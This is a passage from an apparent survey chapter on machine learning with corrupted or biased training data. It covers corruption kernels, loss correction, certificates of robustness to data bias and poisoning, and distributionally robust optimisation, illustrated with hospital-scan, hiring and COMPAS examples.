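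Input corruption also changes the model class. Suppose a software fault erases the mark from 30% of marked scans, chosen at random. The mark rule, applied to the faulty scans, behaves like a rule on the clean scans that predicts "sick" for only 70% of marked patients. The developers' list of four rules contains no such rule, so they are in effect choosing from a different list. Iacovissi and colleagues conclude that the effects of input corruption on the loss and on the model class generally cannot be separated.

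They derive a version of the equality for each of the seven pairs. These qualitative results show which part of the learning problem a corruption alters, but do not rank corruptions by the damage they do.

### Correcting the loss for flipped labels

If label corruption acts like a change of loss, a developer can try to choose a loss that the corruption turns into the intended one. *Learning in the Presence of Corruption* (2015) defines this corrected loss in Theorem 1 and shows that the correction is possible exactly when the corruption kernel is "reconstructible", meaning that a linear map can undo its effect.

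Take labels that flip with probability 0.2. The kernel and its inverse are

```
K   = [ 0.8  0.2 ]        K⁻¹ = [  4/3  -1/3 ]
      [ 0.2  0.8 ]              [ -1/3   4/3 ]
```

For a prediction of "sick", the 0–1 loss is 0 if the true label is "sick" and 1 if it is "healthy". Multiplying the pair (0, 1) by the inverse gives the corrected losses:

- If the recorded label is "sick": (4/3 × 0) − (1/3 × 1) = −1/3
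- If the recorded label is "healthy": (−1/3 × 0) + (4/3 × 1) = 4/3

Averaging over the flips gives the clean losses. A sick patient is recorded as "sick" with probability 0.8, so the expected loss is 0.8 × (−1/3) + 0.2 × 4/3 = 0. For a healthy patient, it is 0.2 × (−1/3) + 0.8 × 4/3 = 1. The method makes the errors cancel only on average, without identifying which labels are wrong.

This cancellation requires more data. The bound on the error of ERM in *Learning in the Presence of Corruption* is proportional to the largest absolute loss divided by √n, so the number of examples n needed for the same bound grows with the square of the largest absolute loss.

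| Flip probability | Corrected losses | Examples needed for the same bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 and 1 | 1× |
| 0.1 | −0.125 and 1.125 | 1.3× |
| 0.2 | −0.33 and 1.33 | 1.8× |
| 0.4 | −2 and 3 | 9× |
| 0.45 | −4.5 and 5.5 | 30× |

At 0.5 the inverse does not exist, because the recorded labels carry no information. Iacovissi and colleagues add that negative losses can make optimisation difficult.

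The correction also works when flip rates depend on the input. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) gives the formula, which divides by one minus the sum of the two flip rates at each input. For the minority's marked scans, "sick" becomes "healthy" at a rate of 10/19 and the reverse never happens, so the divisor is 9/19. The corrected losses are:

| Prediction | Recorded "sick" (90 scans) | Recorded "healthy" (140 scans) | Total |
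|---|---|---|---|
| "Sick" | −10/9 | 1 | 40 |
| "Healthy" | 19/9 | 0 | 190 |

The totals equal the numbers of errors the two predictions would make on the true labels, and ERM again selects the mark rule. So loss correction can undo a targeted poisoning attack if the developer knows which records the attacker targeted and how often their labels were flipped. This is a demanding condition, because the developer cannot detect an attack from the altered counts alone. The doctor's re-reading would help. If it found 14 sick patients among 20 of the "healthy" scans, the developer would estimate that 98 scans had been relabelled, a flip rate of 98/188, or 52%. With a sample of only 20, this estimate has a wide margin of error.

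Iacovissi and colleagues propose another way to reverse a kernel, which they call the Bayesian inverse or cleaning kernel. It uses Bayes' theorem to compute the probability of each original example given the corrupted one. Unlike the matrix inverse, it always exists under their assumptions and never produces negative losses from non-negative ones. But computing it requires knowing the clean distribution as well as the corruption.

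At the first hospital, that requirement is close to circular. Suppose every label there flips with probability 0.2. Because the disease is so much more common among scans with a mark, a recorded "sick" is then correct 95% of the time for those scans and only 5% of the time for the rest. The cleaning kernel therefore has to depend on the scan, even though the corruption did not. To compute it, the developer must already know the chance of disease given each scan, which is what the classifier was supposed to learn. The paper's worked example uses only the overall share of each label. At the hospital, this would treat a recorded "sick" as 50% reliable with or without a mark, and the mark rule's corrected risk would be 26% instead of 5%. The matrix inverse gives 5% without requiring the clean distribution.

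### Why the same correction fails for inputs

A standard corrected loss takes two things, the rule's prediction and the recorded label. With corrupted inputs, these are not enough.

Suppose a faulty scanner turns clean scans A and B into A′ and B′. A rule might predict "healthy" for both corrupted scans, but "sick" for A and "healthy" for B. If both patients are healthy, the rule's loss on the clean scans is 1 for A and 0 for B. A corrected loss that depends only on the prediction and the label, which are both "healthy" for A′ and B′, has the same value in both cases, so it cannot match both clean losses.

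Iacovissi and colleagues construct such a case with a small neural network. Its two hidden units output zero for a whole region of inputs, where the network gives each class a probability of 0.5. The researchers choose a transformation that maps two points in this region to places where the network's predictions differ, so no loss based on the prediction at the observed point can reproduce both clean losses.

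The way out is a "generalised" loss that takes the whole rule as an argument. For each corrupted scan, the developer would list the clean scans it might have come from, apply the rule to each of them, and average the losses according to their probabilities:

corrected loss(h, x′, y′) = E[loss(h(X), Y) given x′, y′]

The paper derives formulas of this kind for all seven pairs, assuming that the cleaning kernel splits into an input part and a label part and that a best rule exists in the model class. The first assumption is restrictive because the inverse of a one-step corruption generally does not split this way. The formulas also require a cleaning kernel, which in turn requires knowledge of the clean distribution. Iacovissi and colleagues take the formulas as evidence that loss correction becomes much harder once inputs change, and do not offer them as a practical tool.

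The negative result is specific to losses that depend only on the prediction and the label, so it does not prove that learning from corrupted inputs is impossible. For example, a developer who can crop the marks out of the images does not need to correct the loss for them.

### Missing patients and mixed classes

Under-representation is one of the most common sources of unwanted bias, and it fits the framework badly. Suppose that the two patient groups are equally large in the area a hospital serves, and that the hospital records every majority patient but only one minority patient in nine. Its records will be 90% majority and 10% minority. This is selection bias, and the usual definition describes it with a weight α(z) for each example:

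P_train(z) = α(z) P0(z)

Here α is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 for the majority and 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 for the minority. A Markov kernel must assign each example a total probability of 1, but this weighting assigns 1.8 to each majority patient and 0.2 to each minority patient. Weighting is Markovian only if every weight is 1, which leaves the data unchanged. In this sense, selection bias lies outside the Markovian class.

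The exhaustiveness theorem still guarantees that some kernel links the two distributions. One such kernel rewrites 80% of minority records as randomly chosen majority records. It produces the right proportions but wrongly implies that the hospital recorded minority patients and then disguised them. A correction based on this kernel would treat 44% of the majority records as disguised minority patients and would need a model of the minority to replace them. Weighting needs only the group sizes, and gives each minority record a weight of 5 and each majority record a weight of 5/9.

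Some authors define selection bias differently, as the distribution of examples given that a selection variable equals 1. Iacovissi and colleagues show that this version does have a Markovian form, but the kernel they build draws a new example from the training distribution regardless of the original. They warn that the two definitions are not equivalent, although researchers have used them interchangeably.

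Weighting works only if every kind of example in the clean distribution also appears in the training distribution. If the hospital had recorded no minority patients, weighting its records could not correct for their absence.

Mutually contaminated distributions are the paper's other difficult case. In this model, each recorded class is a mixture of the true classes:

P_train(x | recorded class m) = Σ π(m, k) P0(x | true class k), summing over k

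A hospital might label 1,000 scans from confirmed cases "sick" and add 3,000 unlabelled scans as its "healthy" class, although 20% of the unlabelled scans come from sick patients. The mixing proportions give the share of each true class within a recorded class, whereas a corruption kernel gives the probability of each recorded class for a given true class. The overall share of recorded "sick" labels, 25%, depends on how many unlabelled scans the hospital added, so it can't be used to estimate the disease rate. The definition does not describe a kernel acting on clean examples, though again some kernel can reproduce the result. Earlier work had presented class-conditional label noise as a special case of this model. Iacovissi and colleagues accept that the two can coincide for certain parameter values but argue that, as originally defined, neither is a special case of the other.

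Selection bias is the more serious exception for unification. Liu and colleagues' comparison of fairness with distribution shift depends largely on changes in the mix of groups, which are naturally described by a set of weights. The kernel framework can represent the outcome of selection, but its corrections follow from the mechanism, and the selection mechanism is not a kernel.

### A poisoner who sees the whole sample

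The kernels in this framework act on one example at a time. If each clean example passes through the same kernel independently, the corrupted examples remain independent. A poisoner who inspects all the records before choosing which to alter can make them dependent. Diochnos allows for this with a separate notation for a sample that arrives in a single call, in which later examples may depend on earlier ones and on how the adversary corrupted them.

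In the hospital example, a contributor who can count the records needs to relabel exactly 76 of the 190 marked scans from sick minority patients. A kernel that relabels each of them with probability 0.4 also changes 76 on average, but the number varies, and the attack succeeds only about half the time. With a probability of 0.5, it changes 95 on average and succeeds more than 99% of the time. Knowing the sample lets the attacker change somewhat fewer records here, but an attacker without that knowledge can do nearly as well.

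In *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries*, Blanc, Lange and colleagues (2021) compared adversaries who can corrupt only the distribution with adversaries who see the sample first. They proved the two effectively equivalent for statistical query algorithms, which use the data only through estimated averages. They proved the same for all algorithms when the adversary can only add examples. Blanc and Valiant showed that the equivalence extends to every type of corruption if the learner has a larger sample. A kernel can describe an adversary who corrupts only the distribution, so a learner that withstands every kernel within some limit can be converted into one that withstands a poisoner who has the same limit but sees the whole sample first.

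Even with that conversion, loss correction works only for the kernel it was designed for. If a developer assumes that each label is flipped at random with 20% probability, but a poisoner relabels only sick minority patients, the errors no longer cancel.

Dependence between examples can also do harm when every example is correctly labelled. In *Learning with Monotone Adversarial Corruptions* (Larsen, Pabbaraju and Shetty, 2026), an adversary looks at a clean dataset and inserts extra points, all with their true labels. These points can harm the performance of every known optimal algorithm for binary classification. This need not conflict with Blanc and Valiant's result, because an optimal algorithm uses as few examples as possible and Blanc and Valiant's conversion needs more.

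Formally, one could define a kernel that takes a whole dataset and returns another. But the taxonomy sorts kernels by their effect on one input and one label, and would place almost every such attack in the residual class. The paper also doesn't cover sampling. Its equalities compare distributions, and Iacovissi and colleagues say the next step for their theory is to extend it to finite samples. Until someone does this, a developer worried about this kind of poisoner has to reason directly about sets of possible datasets.

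## Checking predictions against every dataset that might have been collected

A developer who suspects biased records usually cannot tell which ones are wrong, but may know what kind of error to expect and roughly how many records it affects. In *Certifying Robustness to Programmable Data Bias in Decision Trees*, Meyer, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2021) use this knowledge to define the set of datasets that might have been collected. They then check whether a particular prediction would be the same if the learner had used any other dataset in the set. If so, the developer can conclude, without finding the suspected errors, that they cannot have changed that prediction.

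The "bias model" works backwards from the observed data to the datasets that might have been collected, and unlike a Markov kernel, it uses no probabilities. It therefore covers a poisoner who inspects the whole sample before altering it, as long as the changes stay within the stated limits.

### Three operations on a dataset

A bias model B takes the observed dataset T and returns the set B(T) of all datasets that might have existed without the bias. Meyer and colleagues build these sets from three operations.

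| Operation | Datasets in the set | Problems it can express |
|---|---|---|
| Missing (up to m) | T plus at most m new records | Under-representation of a group |
| Flip (up to l) | T with at most l labels changed | Prejudiced decisions, labelling errors, label poisoning |
| Fake (up to k) | T without at most k of its records | Records planted by an attacker, over-collection of a group |

Each operation reverses a suspected error, so "missing" adds records and "fake" deletes them. The cause of an error doesn't affect the set of possible datasets, so ten wrongful rejections by a prejudiced manager and ten labels flipped by an attacker lead to the same calculation.

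Each operation also has a targeted version that applies only to records meeting a condition. For example, a developer can specify that up to ten women wrongly received a negative job evaluation, while all the men's labels stay fixed. At the hospital, the contributor's attack corresponds to at most 100 label flips among minority patients' marked scans labelled "healthy".

Operations can be combined, and their order matters. A missing record must be added before its label can be flipped or the record deleted. Meyer and colleagues prove that adding, then flipping, then deleting produces every dataset that any other order could produce. If an attacker replaced records, two operations are needed, one to delete the planted records and one to restore the originals.

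### Training on all the datasets at once

A learning algorithm is pointwise robust on an input x if it predicts the same label for x after training on any dataset in B(T):

there is a label i such that h_T′(x) = i for every T′ in B(T)

Training a model on each dataset and comparing the predictions would check this directly, but there can be too many datasets. There are more than 10²³ ways to choose which ten of 1,000 women have wrong labels, and if a feature can take any real value, a single missing record makes the number of possible datasets infinite.

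Meyer and colleagues instead use abstract interpretation, a program verification technique that runs a program on a compact description of many inputs. They apply it to decision trees, which classify people through a series of questions, and replace the numbers in the learning algorithm with intervals.

The hiring example has nine past applicants and a decision tree with only one question. The learner picks the question that best separates accepted from rejected applicants, which here is whether the test score is 3 or lower. The company rejected all four applicants who scored 3 or lower and accepted four of the five who scored higher. Since 4/5 is more than half, the tree accepts anyone who scores above 3.

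Suppose the company may have wrongly rejected one Black applicant. It rejected two, with scores of 1 and 8, so the set contains three datasets, the original and one for each possible correction. The best question is the same in all three. Among applicants scoring above 3, the accepted share is 4/5 in the original and 5/5 if the rejection of the applicant who scored 8 is corrected. The algorithm records this share as the interval [0.8, 1]. A new Black applicant who scores 7 falls in this group. The whole interval lies above one half, so every dataset leads to acceptance and the prediction is certified.

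With three datasets, training three trees would be just as easy. The advantage of intervals is that their cost doesn't depend on counting the datasets. For a branch with n records, c of which have a given label, the possible share of that label is:

- **Up to m missing records:** from c/(n + m) to (c + m)/(n + m)
- **Up to l flipped labels:** from (c − l)/n to (c + l)/n
- **Up to k fake records:** from (c − k)/(n − k) to c/(n − k)

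These formulas apply when the branch has enough records of each label to flip or delete.

The best question may differ between datasets, so the algorithm computes an interval for how badly each question separates the labels and keeps every question that might be the best. It then follows the new applicant through each remaining question and collects the possible predictions. If they are all the same label, the algorithm certifies the prediction.

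The missing-records formula shows how strict a worst-case guarantee is. Suppose the hospital recorded only one minority patient in nine, leaving 1,000 records, 800 of them for healthy patients, and 8,000 missing. In a branch containing just these patients, the healthy share could be anywhere from 800/9,000 to 8,800/9,000, or 9% to 98%. A prediction of "healthy" could be certified only if fewer than 600 patients were missing. The bias model allows all the missing patients to be sick, whereas weighting the records, as in the earlier correction for selection bias, assumes that they resemble the recorded ones.

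### How many predictions received certificates

Meyer and colleagues tested the method on three datasets common in fairness research. Adult Income, which is used to predict who earns a high income, has 32,561 training records. COMPAS has 4,629 records of criminal defendants, and Drug Consumption has 1,262 records. The decision trees were small, with two levels of questions for Adult Income and one for the others. The table shows the percentage of test predictions that they certified when a given share of the training labels might be wrong.

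| Dataset and possible errors | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 1.0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug Consumption, any label | 94.5 | 94.5 | 92.1 | 7.1 |
| COMPAS, any label | 71.5 | 47.8 | 20.6 | 3.0 |
| COMPAS, positive labels of Black defendants | 81.9 | 71.5 | 50.5 | 24.2 |
| Adult Income, any label | 72.9 | 70.2 | 34.8 | Out of memory |
| Adult Income, negative labels of women | 97.0 | 74.4 | 71.0 | 25.8 |

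On COMPAS, 0.4% is only about 18 labels. Certification rates were higher when the errors were confined to one group, because fewer datasets were possible. Missing records did less damage than flipped labels on COMPAS and Adult Income. A flip is equivalent to deleting one record and adding another with the opposite label.

The method is sound but not complete: every certificate it issues is correct, but some robust predictions receive no certificate. The hiring example shows one reason. The learner measures how mixed a branch is by its Gini impurity, the sum of p(1 − p) over the labels, where p is each label's share. With 80% to 100% accepted and 0% to 20% rejected, interval arithmetic gives a maximum of 0.4. The true maximum is 0.32, because the two shares must add up to 1. Deeper trees add to the problem, because the method must allow for all the errors falling in either branch of a split.

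A prediction that fails certification may therefore still be robust. To find fragile predictions, the researchers took 100 COMPAS defendants and retrained the tree on 10,000 randomly altered datasets. With up to 0.5% of labels changed, the prediction for four defendants reversed in at least one dataset. The researchers had certified 9.3% of predictions as robust at that level, so about 87% were neither proved robust nor shown to be fragile.

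### Gaps between groups

When any 0.4% of the COMPAS labels might be wrong, Meyer and colleagues could certify predictions for 50.4% of white women, 38.8% of white men and no Black defendants. Loose intervals could explain part of this difference. But retraining with a random 3% of labels changed also reversed predictions more often for Black defendants (50% of women and 37% of men) than for white defendants (29% of women and 27% of men). The researchers conclude that the gap comes from the data. The question that best separates the labels does so less cleanly for Black defendants than for white women.

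The choice of bias model changed the result, although both models describe unequal policing. Under one model, police may have over-policed Black people, so only Black defendants' positive labels could be wrong. With 1.1% of labels in doubt, the researchers could certify predictions for 32.9% of white defendants and no Black defendants. Under the other, police may have under-policed white people, so only white defendants' negative labels could be wrong. The gaps between groups then almost disappeared, and Black men had the highest certification rate.

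### Exact answers for linear regression

For linear regression, Meyer, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2022), in *Certifying Data-Bias Robustness in Linear Regression*, give a test that is both sound and complete. It covers errors in labels only. Least-squares regression has a closed-form solution, which makes the prediction for an input x a weighted sum of the training labels:

prediction = z₁y₁ + z₂y₂ + … + zₙyₙ

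The weights z depend on x and on the training inputs, but not on the labels. Changing label yᵢ by δ therefore changes the prediction by exactly zᵢδ. To find the worst effect of k wrong labels, the algorithm calculates the most that each label could raise the prediction and adds up the k largest amounts. It then does the same for the most that each label could lower the prediction.

In the paper's small example, the labels are 3 and 4 and the weights are −1 and 2, so the prediction is −3 + 8 = 5. If one label may be wrong by up to 1, changing the first moves the prediction by at most 1 and changing the second moves it by at most 2, so the prediction stays between 3 and 7. This proves that the prediction is robust for a user who can tolerate an error of 2. If the user can tolerate only 1, changing the second label by 1 is a counterexample.

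The same method handles yes-or-no classification by checking whether the prediction can cross the cut-off. With 1% of labels in doubt, 72.8% of COMPAS predictions were robust, compared with the 3.0% that the tree method could certify. The models and data splits differ, so the gap does not directly measure how many robust predictions the tree method missed. On an income dataset from Wisconsin, only 50.7% were robust at 1%. Because the test is exact, each of the other 49.3% would change under some change to 1% of the labels.

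The exact test repeats its calculation for every input. A faster version computes an interval for each of the model's coefficients once, then reuses those intervals for every input. It checked 10,000 people in 22 seconds instead of 442, but it is incomplete, like the tree method.

The researchers also compared income data from five states. The gap in robustness between Black and white people was largest in Wisconsin and Oregon, where the data include very few Black people, and small in Georgia, Louisiana and Maryland. The researchers suspect that better representation makes predictions more robust but say that this needs further work.

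### The dataset multiplicity problem

The same researchers later placed this work in a broader argument about uncertainty, *The Dataset Multiplicity Problem* (Meyer, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2023). Earlier research on "predictive multiplicity" had shown that equally accurate models can disagree about individual people. Meyer et al. argue that slightly different decisions about collection or labelling would also have produced another reasonable dataset, and perhaps a different prediction.

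In one example, a company uses its current salaries to decide what to pay a new employee. A model trained on those salaries proposes $73,000. If discrimination may have lowered each woman's salary by up to $10,000, the set of possible datasets contains every version of the data that raises women's salaries by up to $10,000 each. Models trained on these datasets would offer the new employee between $68,000 and $83,000. The company can report that range instead of a single figure that looks more certain than it is.

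Someone still has to choose which possible datasets to include. The company could equally assume that men are overpaid by up to $10,000, which gives different datasets and can change the conclusions about who is affected. Meyer and colleagues recommend consulting experts in the subject, but they hold that any choice is a normative judgment.

They also discuss withholding a prediction that is not robust, or sending the case to a person. Giving everyone the best outcome in their range would avoid harming individuals, but it is rarely possible when loans or jobs are limited. If many predictions are not robust, the developer may need better data or a different learning algorithm. In their regression experiments, stronger regularisation, which penalises large coefficients, made predictions more robust but somewhat less accurate.

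### Certificates for neural networks

A neural network has no closed-form solution. Training adjusts its parameters in many small steps, and each step depends on the previous ones. Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, track the lowest and highest value that each parameter could have after every step. *Abstract Gradient Training*, as they call the method, works as follows:

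1. Start every parameter at its known initial value.
2. For each training example, bound the gradient, which determines how the example moves the parameters. The bound covers every parameter value still possible and every change an attacker could make to the example.
3. For each parameter, assume that the attacker corrupts the n examples that would move it furthest, and widen its interval accordingly.
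4. Repeat until training ends, then check whether any parameters within the final intervals would change the prediction.

Suppose a batch has 100 examples, one of which may be corrupt, and every gradient lies between −1 and 1. Replacing one gradient changes the average by at most 0.02. With a step size of 0.1, this changes the updated parameter by at most 0.002. The interval at the next step must cover this uncertainty as well as any new corruption, so the intervals keep widening. They widen more slowly with larger batches because each corrupt example has less effect on the average.

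The guarantee applies only to one starting point and one order of the data. It is also loose, because step 3 can pick different corrupt examples for different parameters, which no real attacker could do. The bounds get looser as networks get wider or deeper.

Sosnin and colleagues obtained useful guarantees mainly for small networks and for fine-tuning. In one test, they trained a network on retinal scans, then retrained only its final layer on scans of a new disease category. About 20% of the new category's labels in each batch could be wrong before the guaranteed accuracy fell to that of the original network. They also retrained the last few layers of a network that predicts steering angles for self-driving cars. On handwritten digits, an older defence always gave stronger guarantees. It trains thousands of models on separate parts of the data and combines their votes, so a corrupt record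 can affect only one vote. That takes about 20 hours, whereas Sosnin and colleagues' method takes seconds and leaves the original training procedure largely intact. *FullCert* (2024) is another method for certifying both training and inference.

Tighter bounds are possible but take much longer to compute. In *Abstract Gradient Training*, Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025) trained a ten-parameter model on 128 points and allowed for one wrong label. The interval method took 2.2 seconds and produced intervals with a combined width of 339.7. Encoding the whole training run as an optimisation problem reduced the width to 15.3 but took 54 minutes.

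*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) gives the first sound and complete certificate for gradient-based training. It puts the attacker's choices, every training step and the final test into a single optimisation problem. Any solution is a working attack, and a solution proven optimal shows that no attack does more damage. The experiments used single-layer models with 80 to 320 training records. On one dataset of 100 points, the solver could prove within an hour that it had found the worst attack only when fewer than six labels were flipped. With more flips it still gave a valid bound, while earlier interval methods could not guarantee any accuracy above 0% in any setting tested.

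### A stable prediction can be unjust

A certificate is reliable only if its bias model allows for the errors actually in the data. Suppose a tree trained on the hospital's altered records puts the minority's marked scans in one branch, with 90 labelled "sick" and 140 labelled "healthy". If the developer suspects that at most 20 of the "healthy" labels are wrong, the true share of sick patients would be at most 110/230, or 48%, and the prediction "healthy" would receive a certificate. In fact, 100 of those labels are wrong and 83% of the patients are sick. If the developer had allowed for 100 wrong labels, the possible share of sick patients would have ranged from 39% to 83%, and the prediction would not have received a certificate.

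A prediction can be robust under a correct bias model and still be unfair. For example, a learner that ignores its data and rejects every applicant from one district is perfectly robust. Sosnin and colleagues therefore distinguish a "certified stable" prediction, which cannot change, from a "certified correct" one, which also matches the known label. But if that label is an arrest record, a certified correct prediction may still reproduce the bias in policing. Meyer and colleagues warn of "fairwashing", in which people treat a certificate as evidence that a decision is trustworthy even though the bias model or the task itself is unsound.

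Certificates can, however, bound how much the suspected errors could affect a fairness measure. Suppose a classifier has a demographic parity gap of 4 points on a set of test patients, and 95% of its predictions in each group have certificates. Training on another dataset in the set could change each group's rate of positive predictions by at most 5 points, so the gap on those patients could not exceed 14 points.

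## Minimising loss on the worst plausible distribution

The certificates for data bias test a finished prediction against every dataset that the developer might have collected. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) brings the worst case into training instead. The developer chooses an ambiguity set 𝒬 of distributions that the model might face, and the learner picks the parameters θ whose worst expected loss over that set is lowest:

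minimise over θ: maximum over Q in 𝒬 of E_Q[loss(θ; X, Y)]

*Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) traces the method to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied how much stock a newsvendor should order when only the mean and variance of demand are known. Early ambiguity sets contained every distribution with given means and variances. Very different distributions can share those values, so these sets include implausible ones. In the 2010s researchers began to use all distributions within a chosen distance of the data, and when that distance is zero, the method reduces to empirical risk minimisation (ERM).

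The case for DRO as a common model is that the objective stays the same while the ambiguity set changes to suit the problem. Loss correction also requires the developer to know how the data went wrong, whereas a DRO guarantee requires only an ambiguity set that contains the test distribution. The loss on that distribution then cannot exceed the worst loss over the set.

| Ambiguity set | Problem it expresses | What the developer must supply |
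|---|---|---|
| The training distribution alone | None (this is ERM) | Nothing |
| All mixtures of listed groups | Subpopulation shift, high error in a known group | The group of every training example |
| All subpopulations above a minimum size | High error in an unknown group | The minimum size |
| All distributions within some distance | General shift, corrupted training data | The distance and the radius |

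### Mixtures of known groups

Suppose a model has an average loss of 0.1 on a group that makes up 90% of the data and 0.5 on the other 10%. Its average loss is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.14. If the smaller group has share q at deployment, the loss becomes

0.1(1 − q) + 0.5q = 0.1 + 0.4q

This rises with q, so the worst mixture consists entirely of the smaller group and the worst-case loss is 0.5. A second model with a loss of 0.2 on both groups has a higher average loss but a worst-case loss of only 0.2, so DRO picks it, while ERM picks the first model.

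Mixtures also describe selection bias, which fits badly into the kernel framework. If a hospital recorded only one in nine of its minority patients and the true population is evenly split, then q is 0.5 and the first model's true loss is 0.3. The guarantee of 0.5 covers this case even if nobody knows how many patients are missing.

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, applied this version, known as group DRO, to large neural networks. They formed one group for each combination of label and suspected spurious feature. At the invented hospital, group DRO would select the mark rule if the groups were the two patient groups, but the even tissue rule if they were defined by disease and mark.

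The table gives worst-group accuracy on test data, in per cent, for three datasets. Waterbirds consists of photographs of birds pasted onto backgrounds of land or water, and most waterbirds appear on water. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities, and few of the men are blond. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, and words such as "never" are a misleading clue.

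| Dataset | Training examples | Smallest group | ERM, standard training | Group DRO, standard training | ERM, stopped early | Group DRO, stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 4,795 | 56 | 60.0 | 76.9 | 6.7 | 86.0 |
| CelebA | 162,770 | 1,387 | 41.1 | 41.1 | 25.0 | 88.3 |
| MultiNLI | 206,175 | 1,521 | 65.7 | 66.4 | 66.0 | 77.7 |

Under standard training, group DRO did no better than ERM on CelebA and only slightly better on MultiNLI. The networks were large enough to classify nearly every training example correctly, so the average loss and the worst group's loss were both close to zero, leaving little difference between the two objectives. The errors appeared only on new examples from the small groups. Stopping training early prevents a perfect fit, and the objective then determines which errors remain. A strong penalty on large weights had a similar effect on the two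 image datasets. With early stopping, group DRO's average accuracy was at most 2.8 points lower than ERM's.

The min-max objective therefore protects a group only if low training loss in that group carries over to new members. In one Waterbirds model, training accuracy exceeded test accuracy by 15.4 points in the smallest group and by 1.0 point in the largest. Sagawa and colleagues propose adding C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the group's size and C is a constant the developer tunes, so that training gives small groups extra priority.

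### Subpopulations that nobody has listed

Many developers have no group labels. A company that runs a speech recogniser may not ask its users about their accents, and may not know which accents to ask about. It can still protect every group that makes up at least a share α of the population, by minimising the average loss over the fraction α of people with the highest losses. This average, called the conditional value at risk (CVaR), is an upper bound on the average loss of any group that large.

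In the 90/10 example, if everyone within a group has the same loss, CVaR at α = 10% is 0.5. At α = 20%, half of the worst-served fifth comes from the majority, so CVaR is only 0.3 and no longer bounds the minority's loss. The ambiguity set contains every distribution that makes no example more than 1/α times as common as in the data. The worst case over this set has a convenient form:

CVaR = minimum over η of: η + (1/α) E[max(loss − η, 0)]

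The threshold η separates the worst-served fraction from the rest, and examples with losses below it add nothing to the objective. The learner can adjust η and the model together by ordinary gradient descent.

Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, used a related set, the distributions within a given chi-squared divergence of the data:

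D(Q‖P) = E_P[(Q(Z)/P(Z) − 1)²]

They prove that a radius of (1/α − 1)² is enough to bound the loss of every group with share α or more. For a 10% group, no example is more than ten times as common within the group as in the whole population, so the ratio of the two frequencies minus one is at most 9, and its average square is at most 81. This bound is loose, since the divergence of such a group never exceeds 1/α − 1, or 9. A ball of radius 81 also contains subpopulations as small as 1.2%, so the developer guards against much smaller groups than intended.

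They were concerned about a feedback loop in which users who get poor results leave, so the next round of training data contains fewer people like them and the next model serves the remaining ones worse. In a simulation with two groups of equal size, chance differences were enough to start this process. After about 300 rounds of ERM, one group's accuracy collapsed in most runs, while under DRO it stayed near 80%. They also built autocomplete systems from 366,361 tweets, had 1,000 paid participants test them, and then simulated which users would stay. Among users assigned African-American English tweets, DRO raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and the share who would keep using the system from 0.7 to 0.85, while the other group did slightly worse.

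This protection depends on the loss function. Under the 0–1 loss, misclassified people fill the worst-served 10% first, whichever group they belong to. If a rule's error rate is below 10%, its CVaR is that error rate divided by 0.1. CVaR is 66% for the hospital's majority tissue rule and 70% for the even tissue rule. DRO would therefore choose the majority tissue rule, as ERM does after the marks are cropped out, and the minority would gain nothing. A graded loss, which also measures how confident a wrong answer was, can avoid this if members of the neglected group have consistently higher losses than everyone else.

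Even then, the people with the highest losses may not belong to the group that most needs protection. For this reason, Hashimoto and colleagues call their method unsuitable for decisions about loans, crime or admissions. They also warn that corrupted examples with high losses can easily resemble a minority group.

### From a Wasserstein ball to a norm penalty

If the plausible distributions are defined by a list of groups or a minimum group size, they can differ only in how common existing kinds of example are. A Wasserstein ball also allows the examples themselves to change, as when a new scanner makes every image slightly darker. For an important class of models, a simple formula gives the maximum loss over the ball, without a search through its many distributions.

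Suppose a linear model with weights w has a loss that depends on the input x only through the score w·x. Suppose also that the loss is ζ-Lipschitz in the score, meaning that it changes by at most ζ times the change in the score. Logistic regression and support vector machines satisfy this condition with ζ = 1. Changes to inputs are measured by Euclidean distance, and labels stay fixed.

Any distribution Q within Wasserstein-1 distance ρ of P has a plan that moves the examples of P to those of Q over an average distance of at most ρ. Moving one example from x to x′ changes its score by w·(x′ − x), which is at most ‖w‖ times the distance moved. Its loss rises by at most ζ‖w‖ times that distance. Averaging over all examples gives

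E_Q[loss] ≤ E_P[loss] + ρζ‖w‖

An adversary can come as close to this limit as it likes by moving a few examples a long way. Suppose w = (3, 4), so that ‖w‖ = 5, and ρ = 0.02. The adversary moves one example in 1,000 by 20 units in the most harmful direction, for an average distance of 0.02. That example's score changes by 100, its logistic loss rises by nearly 100, and the average loss rises by nearly 0.1, which is ρζ‖w‖. The min-max problem is therefore equivalent to

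minimise over w: E_P[loss] + ρζ‖w‖

This is ordinary training with a penalty on large weights, which was a standard remedy for overfitting long before this explanation of it. Li and colleagues use this equivalence in their work on contaminated data to avoid solving a min-max problem. They also show why the Lipschitz condition is needed. If the loss grows faster than linearly, as the squared error does, a few distant examples can make the worst-case loss infinite at any positive radius.

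The formula applies to poisoning as well as shift. *Regularization Helps with Mitigating Poisoning Attacks* (2020) centres the ball on the poisoned data. If the ball contains the clean distribution, the penalised loss on the poisoned data is an upper bound on the loss on clean data, so a developer can lower the bound without finding the poisoned records.

The transport cost determines which distributions the ball contains. Turning the first hospital's distribution into the second's requires adding or removing a mark for 45% of patients, with labels unchanged. If adding or removing a mark costs one unit, the second hospital is at distance 0.45. The contributor changed the labels of only 1% of the records, but this cost function assigns infinite cost to any label change, so the attack lies outside every ball of finite radius. To include it, the developer has to assign a finite cost to label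 changes, which changes the penalty. The Euclidean penalty also shrinks the weights on lung tissue, not just the weight on the mark, because the cost does not identify the mark as the unreliable feature.

### Fairness gaps in the worst case

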